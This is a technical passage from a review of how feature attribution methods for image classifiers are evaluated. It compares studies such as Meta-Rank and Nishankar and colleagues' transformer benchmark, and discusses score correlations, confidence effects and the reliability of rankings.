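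Noise in the scores also lowers correlations. If two scores each correlate at 0.5 with a repeat of themselves, the correlation between them will be about 0.5 even if they measure the same thing. Unless each score gives similar results when repeated, a low correlation doesn't show that the two measure different things.

### Agreement across images and across methods

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* compares 14 methods on eight datasets, from small greyscale digits to ImageNet photographs, using 256 correctly classified images from each. It correlates scores across images to test whether a method's maps do well on different scores for the same images. Most correlations between different scores are low.

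Correlations between versions of the same score are much higher. On ImageNet, deletion with the mean colour correlates at 0.87 with deletion using blur and at 0.85 with deletion using noise. The study concludes that different replacements give largely redundant information. Rankings can still reverse, as described earlier, when correlations are this high. Suppose method A beats method B by the same amount on every image with blur, and loses by that amount on every image with noise. The correlation across images could be perfect for each method, although the ranking has reversed.

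Correlations across methods are more relevant to rankings. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues averaged each method's scores over 2,000 images on a ResNet-50, then compared the rankings under black, white and two kinds of random replacement. The correlation (τ) between rankings was below 0.2 for some pairs of replacements when the test removed groups of individual pixels, but stayed above 0.85 when it removed square patches. This fits the finding of Blücher and colleagues that simple replacements are more reliable with a few large patches.

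### Insertion and deletion follow the network's confidence

*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) tested nine attribution methods on 12 convolutional networks: five architectures, each in an ordinarily trained and an adversarially trained version, plus two ResNet-50s trained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images. It scored the maps by insertion, deletion and two comparisons with boxes that people had drawn around objects. The pointing game checks whether the map's highest value falls inside the box. The other comparison turns the map into a box and checks whether it overlaps enough with the human-drawn one.

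Ordinary networks always did better on insertion and adversarially trained networks always did better on deletion, because the networks differ in confidence. The ordinary ResNet-50 gave its predictions an average probability of 0.89, compared with 0.56 for the adversarially trained version. If two networks have curves of the same shape but one starts at 0.9 and the other at 0.45, the second network's insertion and deletion areas are both half as large. This makes its insertion score worse and its deletion score better, regardless of the quality of the maps. Across networks, the correlation between average confidence and average deletion area was 0.88.

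Confidence also explains why insertion and deletion areas correlated at 0.86. A large area is good for insertion but bad for deletion, so maps that did well on one score usually did badly on the other. This correlation mixes images and networks with different confidence levels. For a fixed image and network, all methods share the same starting and final probabilities, so confidence can't give one method an advantage in this way. Nourelahi and colleagues compared eight methods, averaging the results over ten networks, and found Grad-CAM and RISE in the top three on all four scores. Grad-CAM took 34 milliseconds per image and RISE took about 8.5 seconds.

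The two box scores correlated at 0.82 with each other but only between −0.10 and 0.18 with insertion and deletion. These weak correlations must be partly due to confidence, so they don't show how differently the scores would rank methods on a single network.

### How often does the better method win?

The ranking of attribution methods can change from one image to the next, and an average can hide this. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* uses Krippendorff's α to measure how consistent each score's rankings are across images. α is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings agree no better than chance. Most scores had a low α, and no score was the most consistent on every dataset. Consistency was generally highest on the two sets of small greyscale images.

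At least some of the inconsistency in the original version of Sensitivity-n comes from random sampling. Its 100 random sets of pixels are a tiny sample of the possible sets in a large photograph. In the study's 100 repeats of the calculation on the same images, the results varied much less when the test removed sets of connected segments instead of individual pixels. The segment version also ranked methods more consistently across ImageNet photographs.

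The study also counted how often DeepSHAP did better than DeepLIFT, the method it builds on. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT maps for several reference images, so it takes more compute. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60 to 80 per cent of images for most scores. On CIFAR-10 the two were much closer, and on MNIST DeepLIFT did better on most images for almost every score.

The study doesn't establish why, but there are good reasons not to expect DeepSHAP to score best everywhere. The theoretical guarantees apply to exact Shapley values, which DeepSHAP only approximates. Even exact Shapley values don't always give the best removal order when features interact, as the picture with two dogs showed. DeepLIFT's single reference may also match the test's replacement more closely than DeepSHAP's average over several references does.

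Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP tended to do well on scores where DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and Expected Gradients did poorly, and vice versa. The first two produce coarse maps and the other three produce fine ones, and the study suggests that this difference is the cause. If so, these scores measure the resolution of the maps as well as their faithfulness.

### Redundant scores and dummy maps

Stassin and colleagues tested 14 scores for redundancy. They used nine attribution methods and three dummy maps that ignore the network: random values, an edge filter, and a smooth bright spot in the centre. They called two scores potentially redundant if τ was above 0.9, which means the scores could order at most three of the 66 pairs of map types differently.

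Only two pairs of scores came close to this standard in all three set-ups (ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on ImageNet, and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10). The scores in one pair both measure how concentrated a map is. The other pair is max-sensitivity and a version that averages over small changes to the image instead of taking the maximum, with a τ of 0.91, 1.0 and 0.88 in the three set-ups. No pair of faithfulness scores was significantly correlated in all three.

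The dummy maps should rank low on faithfulness, but no faithfulness score ranked all three low every time. On ResNet-50, both removal scores ranked the random map highly, probably because scattered missing pixels disrupt an ordinary network's predictions. One score that adds pixels in order of importance ranked the central-spot map first on one dataset and last on the other.

Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so the central spot can mark useful pixels without using any information about the network. Its good rank therefore isn't necessarily a fault. The same explanation doesn't apply to the random map.

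Dummy maps can also score well on tests of other properties without giving any information about how the network classifies images. The central spot never changes, so it does best on max-sensitivity. The random map changes completely when the network's weights change, so it does well on a test that scrambles the weights.

### Meta-Rank: eight methods in 26 set-ups

Duan, Li and colleagues introduced a benchmark called Meta-Rank in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. It covers eight methods, six convolutional networks and four datasets (aerial scenes, food, places and ImageNet), and removes pixels in both orders. It uses 26 of the 48 possible combinations of network, dataset and removal order.

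Duan and colleagues call a Spearman correlation between rankings strong if it is above 0.8. The correlation was strong in two of 18 comparisons when they changed only the network, five of 18 when they changed only the dataset, and none of nine when they changed only the removal order. ROAD, which hides the shape of the removed region, also gave no strong correlations in four set-ups.

The threshold is strict. With eight methods, if one moves four places and the four it passes each move one, ρ drops to 0.76. Most methods could therefore have kept roughly the same position in many of the comparisons with weaker correlations.

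For a ResNet-18 trained on aerial scenes, the rankings after 100, 150 and 200 passes through the data were almost identical. If random noise caused most of the disagreement between networks, these rankings should have varied too. This suggests that most of the variation between networks is real, although late checkpoints of one training run are nearly the same network. Retraining the same architecture from a different random start would be a better test.

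To combine the 26 rankings, Duan and colleagues count the share of set-ups in which method $p$ beats method $q$ and convert it to log-odds. They then find one number $\kappa$ per method so that

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P(p \text{ beats } q)}{1 - P(p \text{ beats } q)}$$

Eight methods give 28 such equations for eight unknowns, so the numbers can fit them only approximately.

| Method | Combined score |
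|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 2.32 |
| IG | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Input gradient | −0.05 |
| LRP | −0.22 |
| Guided Backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

The gap of 0.25 between the first two methods means the first beats the second in 56 per cent of set-ups, or about 15 of 26, so they are practically tied. Duan and colleagues say Input×Gradient does well because its maps are more stable. Another possible reason is that the top three methods all multiply by the pixel's value or its distance from a reference value, which helps if the test removes pixels by setting them to a similar value.

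Combining many set-ups doesn't remove a bias they all share, and Input×Gradient ranked far lower in other benchmarks. On ResNet-50, it had the worst symmetric relevance gain of the nine methods listed earlier and scored far below Grad-CAM on IDSDS.

### From convolutional networks to transformers

Meta-Rank and the studies by Nourelahi and Stassin left out transformers. Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which people had outlined the objects. They tested one convolutional network, ResNet-50, and seven networks that use some form of attention. Two methods use the attention weights and worked only on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, which leaves 11 methods for comparing networks.

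For the pointing game, the average Spearman correlation between the rankings on two networks was 0.35, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.21 to 0.48. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. Their scores can also be used to calculate how each network's ranking correlates with the ranking on ResNet-50. The figures below are approximate because the published scores have only two decimal places. Grad-CAM++ is a version of Grad-CAM that weights each location separately.

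| Network | How it combines parts of the image | All 11 methods | Without Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVT-v2 | Attention to a shrunken copy of the image | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Swin-B | Attention within shifting windows | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and attention | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| MaxViT-S | Attention within blocks and across a sparse grid | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention between all patches | 0.48 | 0.65 |
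| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention, a cheaper approximation | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | −0.15 | 0.33 |

On this score, the ResNet-50 ranking carries over moderately well to most of the transformers, but not to those with linear attention. On EfficientViT-B2, almost all of the disagreement comes from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, and the other nine methods keep almost the same order. Grad-CAM's score falls from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, below the 0.61 of a randomly placed peak. On EfficientViT-B1, RISE also moves from joint last to joint second.

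Nishankar and colleagues traced Grad-CAM's failure to the last feature maps. In a network with linear attention, every position in those maps draws on the whole image. The maps' strength varied only about half as much across positions as in Swin-B, so Grad-CAM's peak often missed the object.

Grad-CAM++ fails differently because it divides one combination of higher derivatives by another, and the denominator can come close to zero when every patch affects every other. On 100 images, its median max-sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 2.0, but one image reached 523 and raised the mean to 18.1. On MaxViT-S, it produced no usable map for 78 of the 100 images. With windowed attention, it was as stable as Grad-CAM.

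The networks range from 9 to 88 million parameters, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of architecture and size. But Grad-CAM failed on both sizes of EfficientViT, so size is unlikely to explain that failure.

### Why box scores reach 100 per cent

The pointing game tests only whether a map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside the box. The boxes cover 59 per cent of the average image, so a peak at a random position passes that often, and a smooth map centred on the picture does much better. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2, so the test cannot show whether another method is better on these networks.

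Nishankar and colleagues also measured the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline, which covers 18 per cent of the average image. The scores that had been perfect fell to 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55 on this measure, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any network. VarGrad, the variance of the gradient over noisy copies, tied with or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. VarGrad may have an advantage because a variance is an average of squares, and squaring can raise this score, as it can raise mass accuracy, without improving the ranking of the pixels.

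Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, describe a more extreme case in satellite and aerial images. If forest fills the whole picture, even an exact outline of it contains every pixel, so any map gets a perfect score.

Classes that cover much of an image can distort other scores too. In one example, removing the 10 per cent of pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest left the probability of farmland at 0.98, and removing half left it at 0.64, because the remaining fields still showed the class. A faithful map can therefore score badly on deletion. Scores that reward concentrated maps can favour a map that marks only part of the class. For a picture almost entirely of forest, an occlusion map that marked the whole forest scored 0.08, while an LRP map that marked a small part of it scored 0.47.

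### Faithfulness correlation and chance

In Nishankar and colleagues' study, faithfulness correlation hardly separated the methods, with averages ranging only from −0.072 to 0.085. A Friedman test, which checks whether some methods rank consistently higher across the eight networks, gave a p-value of 0.57. The pointing game, max-sensitivity and the concentration of the maps did separate the methods.

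The settings explain much of this result. To save time, the researchers used 20 random sets of pixels per image instead of the software's default of 100. Over 20 sets, correlations between unrelated quantities have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19} = 0.23$. The measured correlations varied by 0.22 to 0.25 from image to image, so the score for a single photograph was practically indistinguishable from chance. Each set contained 224 scattered pixels, or 0.4 per cent of the picture, and removing so few may barely change the network's output. The researchers also took absolute values of every map, which discards the signs that help some methods predict that change.

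More random sets would reduce the noise, but they wouldn't help if removing the pixels has almost no effect. Stassin and colleagues' results suggest that the score can carry some information in other set-ups. On ImageNet, its τ with a related score was 0.82 on ResNet-50 and 0.73 on VGG-16, which would be unlikely if it were pure noise. The Friedman test also detects only differences that repeat across networks, so it can't rule out real differences that are specific to one network.

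The published scores may come from 50 images rather than 1,000. With 1,000 images, chance alone should move an average faithfulness correlation by only about 0.007, but the averages differ by much more, and a sample of 50 would explain most of that spread. In the pointing game, 53 of the 55 scores for five of the networks are multiples of 0.02, which is the pattern that 50 images would produce. If those scores do come from 50 images, a pointing-game score of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.04, and many of the smaller differences between methods could be due to chance. Grad-CAM's fall from 0.98 to 0.55 would still be far too large for chance to explain.

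Nishankar and colleagues used a single random seed and are cautious about small gaps. By their test, two methods must differ by 5.34 places in average rank, nearly half the scale, for the difference to count as established. SmoothGrad had the best average rank in the pointing game, ahead of Grad-CAM, but its lead was large enough to meet that threshold only over the input gradient and Input×Gradient.

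### Larger networks and other pictures

Cedro and Chlebus tested whether larger networks produce maps that better match human outlines. They used five methods on three datasets and compared networks of different sizes within the ResNet, DenseNet and vision transformer families. They found no significant difference in 48 of 90 comparisons. The largest network came first in 11, and a smaller one matched or beat it in the other 31. Most of the differences were small.

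The results also show that the ranking of methods depends on the dataset. The table gives rank accuracy for a ResNet-18, where higher is better. A random map would score about the fraction of the image that lies inside the outline. Feature permutation replaces one patch at a time with the patch in the same position from other images and measures how much the output changes.

| Method | COVID-19 X-rays | Pets | Collapsed-lung X-rays |
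|---|---|---|---|
| Feature permutation | 0.345 | 0.313 | 0.012 |
| Input gradient | 0.283 | 0.337 | 0.024 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.258 | 0.368 | 0.014 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.228 | 0.345 | 0.027 |
| IG | 0.228 | 0.347 | 0.029 |
| Outline's share of the image | 0.181 | 0.297 | 0.014 |

Feature permutation comes first on the COVID-19 images and last on the other two sets. Cedro and Chlebus trained each network three times, and feature permutation's scores varied by no more than about 0.02, so chance in training can't explain its lead on the COVID-19 images. On the pet photographs and the collapsed-lung images, most methods score close to the random level, so the rankings there mostly compare methods that barely match the outline.

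The second score averages the share of positive attribution inside the outline and the share of negative attribution outside it. A random map with both signs scores 0.5. Grad-CAM has no negative values, so it can't score above 0.5 even if all its attribution is inside the outline. On this ResNet-18, Grad-CAM came last partly because of this formula, scoring between 0.01 and 0.18 while the signed methods mostly scored about 0.5.

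### Where the comparisons agree

Studies that include both IG and the input gradient differ on which is better. In Meta-Rank, the combined scores imply that IG does better in about nine removal tests in ten. IG also does better on six of eight networks in Nishankar and colleagues' pointing game. But the input gradient scores slightly higher on Nourelahi and colleagues' box-overlap measure (47.0 against 45.0), though that average includes five adversarially trained networks, which have cleaner gradients. On the COVID-19 images, the input gradient does better than IG for all 11 networks. Lungs look dark on an X-ray, so a black baseline would put IG at a disadvantage.

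Results are more consistent for Grad-CAM. With convolutional networks, it locates objects well in photographs that show one main object. This held in Nourelahi and colleagues' experiments, on Nishankar and colleagues' ResNet-50, and for most of the convolutional networks on the pet photographs. It does less well on X-rays, where the relevant area may be small or spread out.

For transformers, the studies conflict even on the same architecture. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM came first in Nishankar and colleagues' pointing game but last of five methods on the pet photographs. The studies differed in training, scores and the layer that Grad-CAM used. Nishankar and colleagues found that changing the software and the layer reduced Grad-CAM's max-sensitivity on ViT-B/16 from 1.94 to 0.27. A Grad-CAM result on a transformer may therefore not hold at a different layer.
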